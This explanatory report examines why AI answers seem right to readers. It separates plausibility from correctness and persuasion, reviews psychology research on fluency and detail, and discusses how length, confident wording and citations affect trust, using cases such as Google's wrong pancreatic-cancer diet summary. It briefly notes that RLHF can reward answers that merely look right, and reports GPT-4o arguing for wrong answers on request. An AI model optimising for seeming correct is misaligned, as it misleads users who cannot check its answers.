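# Plausibility of AI outputs: why AI answers seem right to people, and how that relates to accuracy, persuasion and trust

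## What plausibility is, and what it is not

The plausibility of an AI output is how likely it seems to readers that the output is right. The subject has grown with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the model answers a question by producing text a small piece at a time. The answer is usually fluent, whether or not it is true. People often ask these systems questions they could not answer themselves, so they have little to judge the answer by except how it looks.

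The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes dangerous recommendations to cancer patients in the AI-generated summaries that Google places above its search results. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which is close to the opposite of the right advice. According to Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* (2025), there are no foods that patients should avoid because of the disease, and those who have lost weight should avoid low-fat and "diet" products.

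It is easy to see why a layperson might still believe Google's summary. The pancreas makes enzymes that break down food, including fat. When the disease interferes with this, fat passes through the body undigested, so eating less of it seems the obvious response. A dietitian knows that capsules can replace the missing enzymes and that the priority is to keep the patient's weight stable, which often takes the calories in fatty food. Nobody seems to have tested lay readers on the summary itself, so the evidence for its appeal is indirect. *Pancreatic cancer nutrition* (2026), a leaflet from the English hospice Dorothy House, describes the low-fat diet as a common question and answers it with a capitalised "NO". The question and the emphatic answer suggest that the idea does occur to people.

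The patient and the dietitian read the same words, containing the same error, and differ only in what they know. Plausibility therefore depends on both the output and its audience, and calling an answer "plausible" is incomplete without saying to whom. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) calls plausibility "a user-dependent property" that varies with the user's knowledge and bias. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021), on software that assigns diagnostic codes to clinical notes, likewise warns that an explanation plausible to a specialist may not be plausible to a layperson.

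In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe a lay reader who finds an explanation convincing because of its technical terms, while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning or invented content. They criticize studies of plausibility because these tend to ignore raters' expertise. An average score from a mixed group can then hide that the best-informed raters recognized the answer's flaws.

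### Three properties that come apart

Correctness is whether an output is right, which doesn't depend on who reads it. A system's accuracy is the share of its outputs that are correct. Persuasiveness is how much an output changes what its audience believes or does. Plausibility also depends on the audience, but it is how right an output seems to them at a given moment rather than how much it changes them.

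Plausibility also comes in degrees. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate answers to everyday questions on a scale from 1 ("impossible") through 3 ("plausible") to 5 ("very likely"). One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and one answer was the bedroom. Some raters saw only the answer, while others also saw short arguments for it, against it, or both, written by a language model. The argument against the bedroom was that many people share one, so it may not be private.

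An output can be correct and implausible. The hospice's actual advice to patients includes cake, crisps and extra cream, which many people would take for a mistake if they met it in a chatbot's answer. An argument can also take plausibility away from a right answer. On questions about social situations, Palta and colleagues found that the average rating of right answers was 4.11 when they stood alone and 2.72 when a counter-argument came with them. The answers had not changed, and the arguments supplied no new facts about the situations. They only pointed to circumstances in which the answer would fail. (In commonsense tests of this kind the "right" answer is the one that people should agree is most plausible, so correctness is a softer notion here than in medicine.)

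The low-fat advice is wrong but plausible, at least to a lay reader. Experts can miss such errors too. Google's 2024 paper on Med-Gemini, its family of medical AI models, included an example in which the system reported an old infarct, an area of dead tissue, in the "basilar ganglia" of a patient's brain. No such structure exists. The name combines the basal ganglia, a region that helps to control movement, and the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem. The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) reports that the paper had more than 50 authors and that medical professionals reviewed it before publication, but the phrase remained until a neurologist, Bryan Moore, noticed it. Google calls it a misspelling, and it may be only that, but readers who knew enough to reject the term still missed it when it was made of two familiar parts.

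A plausible answer may persuade nobody because its readers already believed it. A dietitian who reads that pancreatic cancer requires no special diet will agree without changing their mind. This fits the data from Palta and colleagues, in which the higher an answer was rated without any argument, the less its rating changed when an argument was added. Part of the reason is that a rating near the top of a five-point scale has little room to rise.

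The remaining case is an output that persuades although it seemed doubtful at first. A patient who reads that she should cook with butter may think the advice absurd, then read on about enzymes and weight loss, and change her shopping list. Persuasion here works by raising plausibility, though not necessarily by much. When Palta and colleagues attached a supporting argument to wrong answers, the average rating rose by a little under half a point but stayed below 3, the level labelled "plausible". People also sometimes act on claims they think are unlikely. Someone who reads that a smell could be a gas leak may leave the house even if they put the chance at one in ten.

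These ratings are evidence about plausibility but are only suggestive about persuasion. The people who rated an answer with an argument did not first say what they thought of the answer without it, and the comparison is between averages from separate rounds of rating. Measuring a change of belief directly requires comparing what people believe with and without the output, or before and after it.

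### Other uses of the word

Much of the research on plausibility comes from explainable AI, the study of how to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. Papers in this field mostly apply the word to explanations rather than answers. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and distinguishes it from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) gives nearly the same definition of plausibility.

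"Convincing" can describe an argument that seems right or one that changes minds, and some authors don't distinguish between the two. Jacovi and Goldberg's companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), offers "persuasiveness" as a synonym for plausibility. Both words there mean that an explanation convinces people of the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still gives "persuasiveness" and "plausibility" as alternatives.

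Other definitions are based on agreement with what people already think. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, requires explanations to align with human knowledge and intuition. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a marking scheme for explanations, modelled on those that teachers use for essays. The scheme requires the evidence in an explanation to be plausible and consistent with human reasoning.

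Some technical definitions of plausibility don't depend on a reader's judgment. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have changed a system's decision, for instance how much more income would have secured a loan. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) points out that designers of such methods variously call an explanation plausible when it stays close to the original case, when it uses the right features (such as those a person could change), or when it resembles the data. A computer can check all of these, but the paper argues that only proper user studies can show whether people find the explanations plausible.

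In this report, plausibility means how likely to be right an output seems to a given audience, and persuasiveness means the change it brings about. They need separate terms mainly because an output can seem right without changing anything, as with the dietitian who agrees and learns nothing, or change what someone does without seeming likely, as with the resident who leaves the house on a one-in-ten chance. The distinction also matters in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue, because a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand a decision, not to be talked into it. This is a strong objection to building systems that persuade regardless of the truth. It is a much weaker objection to making correct answers seem correct, which any user would want, because the harm comes when wrong answers seem correct as well.

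A drawback of this choice is that when a study asks people how "convincing" they found an explanation, their ratings may mix the two properties, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

### From seeming right to being accepted

Human judgments of this kind also shape the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, and further training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those they rated highly. Because human ratings are slow and expensive, developers usually train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them, and use its predictions in place of human ratings for most of the training. Raters who cannot check an answer have to judge it partly by its plausibility, so the training can partly reward plausibility.

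A reader's sense of how likely an answer is to be right is not perfectly reliable. Researchers call this kind of reliability calibration, meaning how closely confidence matches the actual rate of being right. If a well-calibrated reader feels 80% sure of each of a hundred answers, about 80 of them will be correct. The term also applies to a model that states its own confidence.

In many experiments, researchers show readers an answer and ask them to judge whether it is correct, yes or no, instead of asking how confident they are. The acceptance rate is the share of answers that readers judge to be correct. It depends on how plausible the answers are and on how demanding the reader is. Someone choosing a film may accept an answer that seems 60% likely to be right, but reject an equally plausible one about the dose of a drug. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that readers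 judge to be correct. Discrimination is how much more often readers accept right answers than wrong ones.

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A reader accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The reader therefore accepts 72 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 14% of the accepted answers are wrong. Now suppose the developer polishes the system's style and changes nothing else, and the reader accepts 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones.

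| | Plain style | Polished style |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 72 (90%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 (false-positive rate) | 12 (60%) | 18 (90%) |
| All answers accepted, of 100 (acceptance rate) | 84 (84%) | 94 (94%) |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 14% | 19% |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 5 points |

The answers are no less accurate than before, but the reader accepts more of them, and a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong. A developer who looked only at the acceptance rate would see a ten-point improvement.

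The general relation is short. If *a* is the system's accuracy, *r* the share of right answers that the reader accepts and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of accepted answers that are wrong = *f*(1 − *a*) / [*ra* + *f*(1 − *a*)].

When *r* and *f* are equal, discrimination is zero and the right-hand side reduces to 1 − *a*. The reader's approval then gives no information about whether an answer is correct, so accepted answers contain errors at the same rate as all the system's answers. In the example that rate is 20%, and the polished style brings the error rate among accepted answers to within one percentage point of it.

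Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, call this share of wrong answers among accepted ones "false trust" and use it as their main measure. Their figures need care when compared with others, because they arranged for half of the answers in their experiment to be wrong so that errors would be common enough to study. The reader of the plain style above, with the same habits, would have a false trust of 40% in that setting instead of 14%. Palod and colleagues also note that a low figure doesn't prove good judgment, since a reader can get one by rejecting everything.

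Researchers sometimes describe readers as "persuaded" when an explanation leads them to judge more answers correct. If readers who see explanations accept more answers than a comparison group who don't, that does show the explanations had an effect. But a single reader accepting an answer doesn't show that this reader changed their mind, because they may have held the same view before seeing it.

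Counting how often readers judge correctly can also mislead. With the plain style, the reader in the example accepts 72 right answers and rejects 8 wrong ones, so 80 of 100 judgments are correct. With the polished style, the total is only slightly lower, at 78. A reader who accepted every answer without looking would also score 80. Compared with that reader, the plain-style reader avoids 8 errors but rejects 8 right answers. Whether that is better depends on how much harm an error would do. The extra caution may not be worthwhile for a trivia question, but it could well be for a patient deciding what to eat during cancer treatment.

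## How people judge whether something is plausible

According to psychologists who study plausibility, a reader builds a mental picture of what a text claims, filling in connections that the words leave out, and compares it with what they already know. They also notice how easily the picture came together, and that feeling of ease affects their judgment. This process is quicker than calculating the chance that an answer is right, which readers seldom do. The steps overlap, and people are often unaware of taking them. Most of the research predates chatbots and used short texts written by people, but readers presumably judge AI answers the same way.

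### Fit with what the reader knows

*A Model of Plausibility* (Connell and Keane, 2006) describes a computer program that carries out the first two steps and rates pairs of sentences, such as one about a waitress dropping a cup and one about the cup smashing. The program has a small store of common knowledge about what must be true for an event to happen. For example, a dog might growl at a fox because it is hunting the fox, which requires that dogs are predators and foxes are prey.

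In the comprehension stage, the program searches this store for chains of conditions, called paths, that would account for the second sentence given the first. In the assessment stage, it measures three things about the paths it has found:

- *P* is the total number of paths. A high number means that prior knowledge corroborates the scenario in many ways.
- *L* is the average number of conditions in a path. A high number means that the explanation is complicated.
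- *N* is the number of paths that need nothing beyond what the sentences mention. The remaining paths involve conjecture, such as some other animal that set the dog growling.

The program's rating, from 0 to 10, rises with *P* and *N* and falls as *L* grows. Four paths with an average of three conditions each, and no conjecture, give a rating of 7.1. Three such paths give 6.5, or 6.1 if one involves conjecture. Each extra path adds less than the one before, so a scenario with 100 paths rates only slightly higher than one with 20.

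| After "The waitress dropped the cup" | *P* | *L* | *N* | Program's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup smashed | 11 | 3.6 | 2 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| The cup was delicate | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| The cup glistened | 2 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| The cup floated | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Across 60 sentence pairs, the program's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Both the program and people rated scenarios highest when the first event would cause the second. Connell and Keane wrote the program's knowledge without looking at the test sentences, which makes the agreement more impressive. But a medical answer draws on far more knowledge than these two-sentence scenes about cups and dogs.

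The formula measures how well a claim fits with what the judge already knows, not whether it is true. A lay reader can get from a failing pancreas to a low-fat diet in two or three familiar steps, each of them true, so the advice seems sensible. A dietitian knows that enzyme capsules help these patients digest fat, so the advice doesn't follow. Someone who has never heard of the capsules can't notice that a fact is missing.

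People also don't always look for connections between events unless something prompts them. In *Making the Implausible Plausible*, Connell (2004) shuffled ordinary pairs of causes and effects to create scenarios such as a surgeon performing an operation and then a candle flickering. Students who simply judged these pairs accepted 31% of them as plausible. A second group, who first had to write down why the later event happened, accepted 65%. A third group, who only had to say how much time passed between the events, accepted 42%. None of the students received evidence that the events were connected, so those who wrote explanations had to invent them.

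The effect was limited to moving ratings to about the middle of the scale. When other students rated the same pairs from 0 to 10, the average was 3.5 without a prompt and 5.2 after explaining the event. Inventing a link can apparently keep people from rejecting a strange claim without making it seem likely to them. Each group had only 12 students, so the exact figures are uncertain. When an AI answer includes a causal explanation, readers don't even have to invent one.

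### Why detail can make a claim seem likelier

If plausibility were simply a rough estimate of probability, adding detail to a claim could never make it more plausible. Every detail is one more thing that could be wrong. In symbols, the probability that A and B are both true is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and since the last term is at most 1, the result can't exceed P(A).

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people's judgments often break the rule that two things can't be more probable together than either one is alone. Their best-known problem describes Linda, a single, outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. When 142 students were asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second option.

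Suppose that 5% of women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and that 40% of those bank tellers are active feminists. Out of 1,000 such women, 50 (5%) are bank tellers and 20 (2%) are feminist bank tellers. Different percentages would change the size of the gap but couldn't reverse it, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

People judge the longer description more probable because it sounds more like Linda. Tversky and Kahneman call this representativeness, meaning how well an outcome matches someone's mental model of a person or situation. When they asked other students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, the average rankings were almost identical to the rankings by probability. When Linda was described only as "a 31-year-old woman", nearly everyone followed the rule.

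Expertise in the subject gave little protection against this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked practising physicians to rank the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have. Shortness of breath is typical of the condition and partial paralysis is not. Over five cases of this type, physicians ranked the combination of a typical and an untypical symptom above the untypical symptom alone 91% of the time on average. Training in statistics helped more. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error when they rated the two statements about Linda on a scale.

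A detail makes a claim seem especially plausible when it supplies a cause. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of mostly professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, typically at 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, typically at 0.47%. In Connell and Keane's terms, the invasion provides a path to the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman found in other problems that an added motive increases plausibility most when it is reasonable, fairly likely in itself and not obvious. Readers would already have thought of an obvious motive.

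The Linda problem may not reveal an error. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many people sensibly take the question to be about something other than mathematical probability, because the description of Linda would be irrelevant if the question were only about the sizes of two groups. They asked 18 students to paraphrase "probability" as it was used in the problem, and only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical. When the students picked meanings from a list, "possibility" came first, followed by "conceivability", with "plausibility" and "reasonableness" tied for third. In another study, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked how many of 200 women like Linda belonged to each group, and none of the 20 participants broke the conjunction rule.

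Differences in wording can't fully explain these results. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement about Linda they would bet on for a chance to win $10, 56% still chose the longer one. In another problem, which involved rolls of a die and never mentioned probability, 65% of students playing for real money chose a sequence that could win only if a shorter option also won.

More recently, Leung, Wong and colleagues ran a preregistered replication of a later version of the experiment with 1,032 participants. They found the effect for Linda, but no evidence that ambiguous wording causes it. A second character sketch, of a man called James, did not produce the effect, so it evidently depends heavily on what the description says.

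The dispute matters less for the study of plausibility than for the study of human rationality. If Hertwig and Gigerenzer are right, many participants judged plausibility when they were asked about probability. Their answers then show directly that a more detailed claim can be more plausible while being less probable.

### How easily the claim comes together

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information. To test its effect on belief, researchers need to change how easy a statement is to read without changing its content. Reber and Schwarz (1999) did this with colour in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They asked 229 students to judge whether 32 statements about cities, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Half the statements were about obscure places. The statements appeared on a white background, some in strong blue or red, which are easy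 to read, and others in paler colours such as yellow or light blue. The students judged the statements in paler colours true about as often as chance would predict, and those in strong colours true more often than that.

The colour of the text has no bearing on geography, so this is a clear case of an irrelevant factor changing how plausible something seems. But the effect is small. Researchers often express such effects as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, which was 0.13 in the colour experiment. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from the easy condition would be higher than one from the hard condition about 54% of the time, against 50% if colour had no effect. Later experiments with colour contrast and typefaces have mostly found effects in the same direction.

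Repetition has a larger effect. People rate a statement as truer when they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. One common explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people take this ease as a sign of truth. The effect can be measured by comparing ratings of the same statement at the first and second encounter, or by comparing repeated statements with new ones, a distinction made in *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010). The paper's analysis of earlier experiments put the effect at *d* = 0.49, so by the same calculation as before, the repeated statement would get the higher score about 64% of the time.

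In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) gathered 182 studies on repetition, published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants in total. They did the review partly because they were concerned about publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than negative ones. Such a bias would make the older estimate too high.

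Not every kind of fluency makes a description more plausible. In an earlier study, Connell and Keane (2004) described the same events in different words, varying how often those words appear together in ordinary text. This had no reliable effect on how plausible people found the events, but the type of connection between the events did. Fluency therefore seems to have a modest effect compared with a good causal story. The effect may still accumulate over a well-written answer, because every sentence is easy to read.

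### What a two-sentence argument can do

An AI answer usually comes with reasons, which can affect both how readers picture the claim and how well it fits with what they know. The experiment by Palta and colleagues, the source of the earlier bedroom example, is a useful test because it concerned everyday life, where ordinary people are as expert as anyone.

They took 100 multiple-choice questions from two standard tests of common sense, half from Social IQA, which covers social situations, and half from CommonsenseQA, which covers general everyday knowledge. For each question they kept the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, which made 200 question-answer pairs. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o write two rationales for each pair, each at most two sentences long, one arguing that the answer was plausible and the other that it was implausible. They told the model to argue its side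 whatever the answer, and to be as creative as it needed to be.

Five people rated each pair with the supporting rationale, five with the opposing one and five with both, for a total of 3,000 new ratings. The ratings without any rationale came from an earlier study in 2024. The table gives the averages on the five-point scale, on which 3 means "plausible".

| | No rationale | For | Against | Both |
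|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, right answers | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social situations, wrong answers | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General knowledge, right answers | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General knowledge, wrong answers | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

The opposing rationales had the largest effect, lowering the ratings of right answers by 1.08 to 1.39 points. Ratings of wrong answers dropped by about half a point, partly because they started lower. When people saw both rationales, the results were between those for each one alone.

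The supporting rationales raised the ratings of wrong answers by about 0.45 points but unexpectedly lowered those of right answers, by 0.26 points on the social questions and 0.44 on the others. For example, one right answer was that a teacher who plays the piano and explains a song to students is in a music room. GPT-4o's rationale, that schools often keep their pianos in music rooms, was correct, but adding it lowered the answer's average rating by a full point.

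Palta and colleagues suggest that such arguments make the answer seem weaker than it is. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that people expect a speaker to say as much as is needed and no more. People don't normally argue for the obvious, so if someone argues that an answer is plausible, a listener may infer that it is *at most* plausible and that there is some doubt about it.

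This explanation fits the data, but the experiment didn't test it against others. The scale may also have contributed. Its middle point, 3, was labelled "plausible", below "likely" and "very likely", and the rationales often used that word. A rater who took the word literally would move towards 3 from above or below, as the averages did. If so, a rationale that described the music room as "almost certain" might not have lowered its rating.

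Language models that rated the same answers also reacted differently from people. Their ratings of right answers rose by 0.25 to 0.42 points when they were shown a supporting rationale. A developer who used a model to predict people's reactions would have wrongly expected these rationales to raise people's ratings of right answers.

All three kinds of rationale also narrowed the gap between people's ratings of right and wrong answers. On the social questions, people rated right answers 1.77 points above wrong ones when they saw no rationale, 1.03 points above with supporting rationales, 0.87 with opposing ones and 0.97 with both. On the general questions, the gap shrank from 1.94 points to between 1.05 and 1.46. People still rated right answers higher on average, but their ratings were a poorer guide to correctness than those given without rationales. The study's design partly explains this,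 since GPT-4o argued for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. A system that argued only for answers it had grounds to treat as correct could have a better effect.

#### Moving a rating without adding evidence

The rationales could change ratings without reporting new facts because common-sense claims are almost never certain or impossible. A dropped glass usually breaks, but not if it lands on a trampoline. Mentioning the trampoline makes someone aware of that possibility without telling them anything about this particular glass, and possibilities that come easily to mind tend to seem more likely.

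In terms of Connell and Keane's model, a supporting rationale gives readers a path to the answer that they might not have found alone. One wrong answer in the experiment was that a police officer who has just stopped a speeding driver will want to run away from the driver. The supporting rationale was that the situation might have turned dangerous. The average rating rose by 0.8 points when readers saw this rationale, even alongside an opposing one that dealing with the driver is the officer's duty. The danger is conjecture, which should count against the path, but a path with some conjecture still makes the answer more plausible than having no path.

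Changing a rating can be reasonable, because people know more than they can recall at any moment and an argument may remind them of something relevant. But poor arguments can also sway them. One question described a person covering their arms with a blanket and asked what they needed to do beforehand. The right answer was to get the blanket from the closet. GPT-4o objected that the person already had the blanket, which ignores the word "beforehand", and the average rating fell by 3.2 points out of a possible 4.

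Single examples like these are weak evidence, because with five raters per item, one unusual rater can move the average by most of a point. The overall averages are more reliable, but the effect of supporting rationales on the social questions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069). The other effects were significant.

All the new raters lived in the United States, spoke English as their main language and had at least an undergraduate degree. GPT-4o wrote every rationale, and was chosen after a small trial in which four people preferred its arguments to those of three other models. The study therefore shows that a language model can shift common-sense judgments, but not how much a typical model would shift them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well write better arguments.

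### When the shortcuts are reasonable

Relying on fluency and detail can be reasonable, since few readers have time to check every claim and a shortcut is worth using if it is right often enough. Pantazi and colleagues (2018) note that a tendency to believe what one is told is efficient where most information is accurate. They add that people often keep using information even after being told it is false, which is harder to defend.

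Similarly, a claim that someone has come across several times is somewhat more likely to be true, because independent people are more likely to agree on a true statement than on any particular false one. There is usually one right answer and many wrong ones. This reasoning fails when the repetitions have a common source, as when ten websites copy the same mistake.

The amount of detail in a person's account is also a clue to whether it is true. Truth tellers typically give more details than liars (*d* = 0.55), according to *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021). This difference is useful on average but far from a reliable test of whether someone is lying, and practitioners often tell the researchers that they can't use it.

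This is compatible with the lesson of the Linda problem. Suppose people who say the corner shop is closed today are right 70% of the time. Those who say it is closed because the owner is at her sister's wedding are right 90% of the time, because hardly anyone would say this without knowing it. The longer claim is less probable in itself, but the fact that someone made it is evidence that they know, which can more than make up for the difference. The conjunction rule applies to two claims judged on the *same* evidence, while a listener who hears a detailed story has gained evidence about the speaker. In the Linda problem, the experimenters wrote both options and nobody claimed that either was true, so the extra detail wasn't evidence that a speaker knew more.

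How well these shortcuts work depends on where the text comes from. A person who doesn't know a subject usually has trouble writing about it smoothly and at length, and may hesitate or stay vague. A language model can produce long, fluent, specific and confidently worded text, with citations, whether or not the facts are right. Fluency and detail are therefore much weaker signs of knowledge in a model's text than in a person's, though readers may respond to them in the same way.

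People usually associate fluency with truth, but they can learn to associate it with falseness, as participants did in the experiments in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2016). This was harder to learn when the fluency came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. Such learning requires feedback about which statements were false, which people may never get when they ask a chatbot questions they can't answer themselves.

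## Which features make an AI answer seem right

Readers who can't check an answer often judge it by visible features, which researchers call cues, such as its length, tone or citations. Some cues make an answer seem more likely to be right when it isn't, and distinguishing them from useful cues requires some simple arithmetic.

### When a cue is worth following

A cue helps readers only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones, a property called cue validity. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, and cites sources in 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. About 71% of the answers with sources are then right, compared with 70% of all answers, so the citations barely help readers pick out the right ones.

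| | With citations | Without citations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, of 700 | 630 | 70 |
| Wrong answers, of 300 | 255 | 45 |
| Share that is right | 71% | 61% |

A reader who knows the chatbot's record should be 70% sure of any answer before looking for citations. Seeing a citation should raise this only to 71%, because wrong answers have citations almost as often as right ones do. If only 30% of the wrong answers had citations, the reader could be 88% sure of an answer with one.

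The general rule uses odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of right answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with the cue).

In the example, the term in brackets is 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06, so odds of 7 to 3 become 7.4 to 3. If the term were 1, the cue should not change the reader's confidence. A missing citation has a larger effect here, since 0.10 ÷ 0.15 is 0.67, which lowers confidence from 70% to 61%.

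Users of a real chatbot don't know these percentages, which can also change from one model to the next. In experiments, researchers can avoid this problem by adding a cue to answers whether or not they are right. The cue is then unrelated to correctness, so any effect it has on readers is unwarranted in that setting, even if relying on the cue serves them well elsewhere.

### Length and detail

Longer explanations make people more confident in an answer but don't seem to help them judge whether it's right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some questions were multiple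 choice, from high school to professional exam level, and others were trivia. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

In one experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of three lengths, and the longer the explanation, the more confident they were in the answer. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations typically had 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest version had about nine words and gave only the answer and a statement such as "I am sure".

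Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, called the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest ones, which is no reliable difference. The same questions appeared with every length, so length carried no information about accuracy. The extra text in long explanations apparently didn't help these readers, even though it gave them more material in which to notice a mistake.

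The other 122 participants read the models' default explanations. Steyvers and colleagues compared these participants' estimates with the models' confidence, which is the probability that a model assigns to its chosen answer. Users don't normally see this probability. The models' confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, depending on the model, while participants' estimates reached only 0.59 or 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that their explanations didn't convey.

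People's estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' confidence, and were mostly too high on the multiple-choice questions. With GPT-3.5, they differed from actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the set was harder for the models than everyday questions would be, and GPT-3.5 answered 55% correctly. Current models are far more accurate, so the size of this gap may well have changed, but that is no reason to think readers have stopped responding to length.

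Length also predicts which answers people prefer. On the website Search Arena, users ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models that can search the web, and vote for the better one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed more than 12,000 of these votes and found that longer answers tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.334 for length. If the coefficient is per standard deviation, as is common in such models, an answer longer by that amount would beat an otherwise equal rival about 58% of the time.

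However, a vote shows which answer someone prefers, not whether it is correct. Someone who asks for travel recommendations may prefer a longer answer because it covers more places. This would explain why the coefficient was less than half as large for simple factual questions, at 0.156. *SciArena* (2025) reports that it was also low, at 0.141, on a similar website where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature.

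Specific details can also make an answer seem right. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked crowd workers which of two answers they trusted more and why. The workers often mentioned concrete examples or named resources, and the examples increased their trust whether or not the examples were factual. These self-reports are weaker evidence than an experiment that adds or removes the examples.

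### Confident wording

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the explanations sounded. Participants were most confident in answers that began with "I am sure", less confident in those with "I am somewhat sure", and least confident in those with "I am not sure". The differences were clear for all three models and both types of question.

The effect was much smaller in a larger, more recent experiment. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The researchers wrote the answers, half of which were wrong. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, one multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and one gave a starting dose five times too high for a blood-pressure drug.

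About 4,100 of the participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, in the form of a label, a percentage or a phrase such as "Plant experts agree". The signs had no connection to whether the answers were correct. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers with a sign of high confidence averaged 3.77 and those with a sign of low confidence averaged 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively, so the signs affected people's judgments as much as correctness did, though both effects were small.

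One likely reason the results differ is that Steyvers and colleagues' participants each saw 40 answers and could notice that some sounded surer than others, while Warren and colleagues' participants saw only one. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when 99 people judged headlines that a model had suggested with various kinds of justification. The justifications made no significant difference when people rated the responses one at a time, but people showed clear preferences when they ranked the responses side by side. People usually read one chatbot answer at a time, so experiments that let them compare answers may exaggerate how much a cue matters in everyday use.

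People also disagree about what a statement of confidence means. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Someone who reads "85%" that way will probably check less than someone who reads it as a 15% chance of error.

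Overstatement can reduce trust. Some of Sharma and colleagues' participants said they trusted a response less when the assistant claimed to have "thought long and deeply". Confident wording could still be a valid cue if developers made it match a model's internal confidence, one remedy researchers have proposed.

### Citations

A citation could make an answer more plausible because readers open the source and find that it supports the answer, or because they take the presence of a source as a good sign. Experiments suggest that the second is much more common.

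Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each, on any subject, and to rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which were at most three sentences long. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. Some of those who saw citations got the top Google results for the answer, and the rest got random links from earlier participants' questions. Both kinds appeared as plain numbers, and readers had to hover over a number to see the web address.

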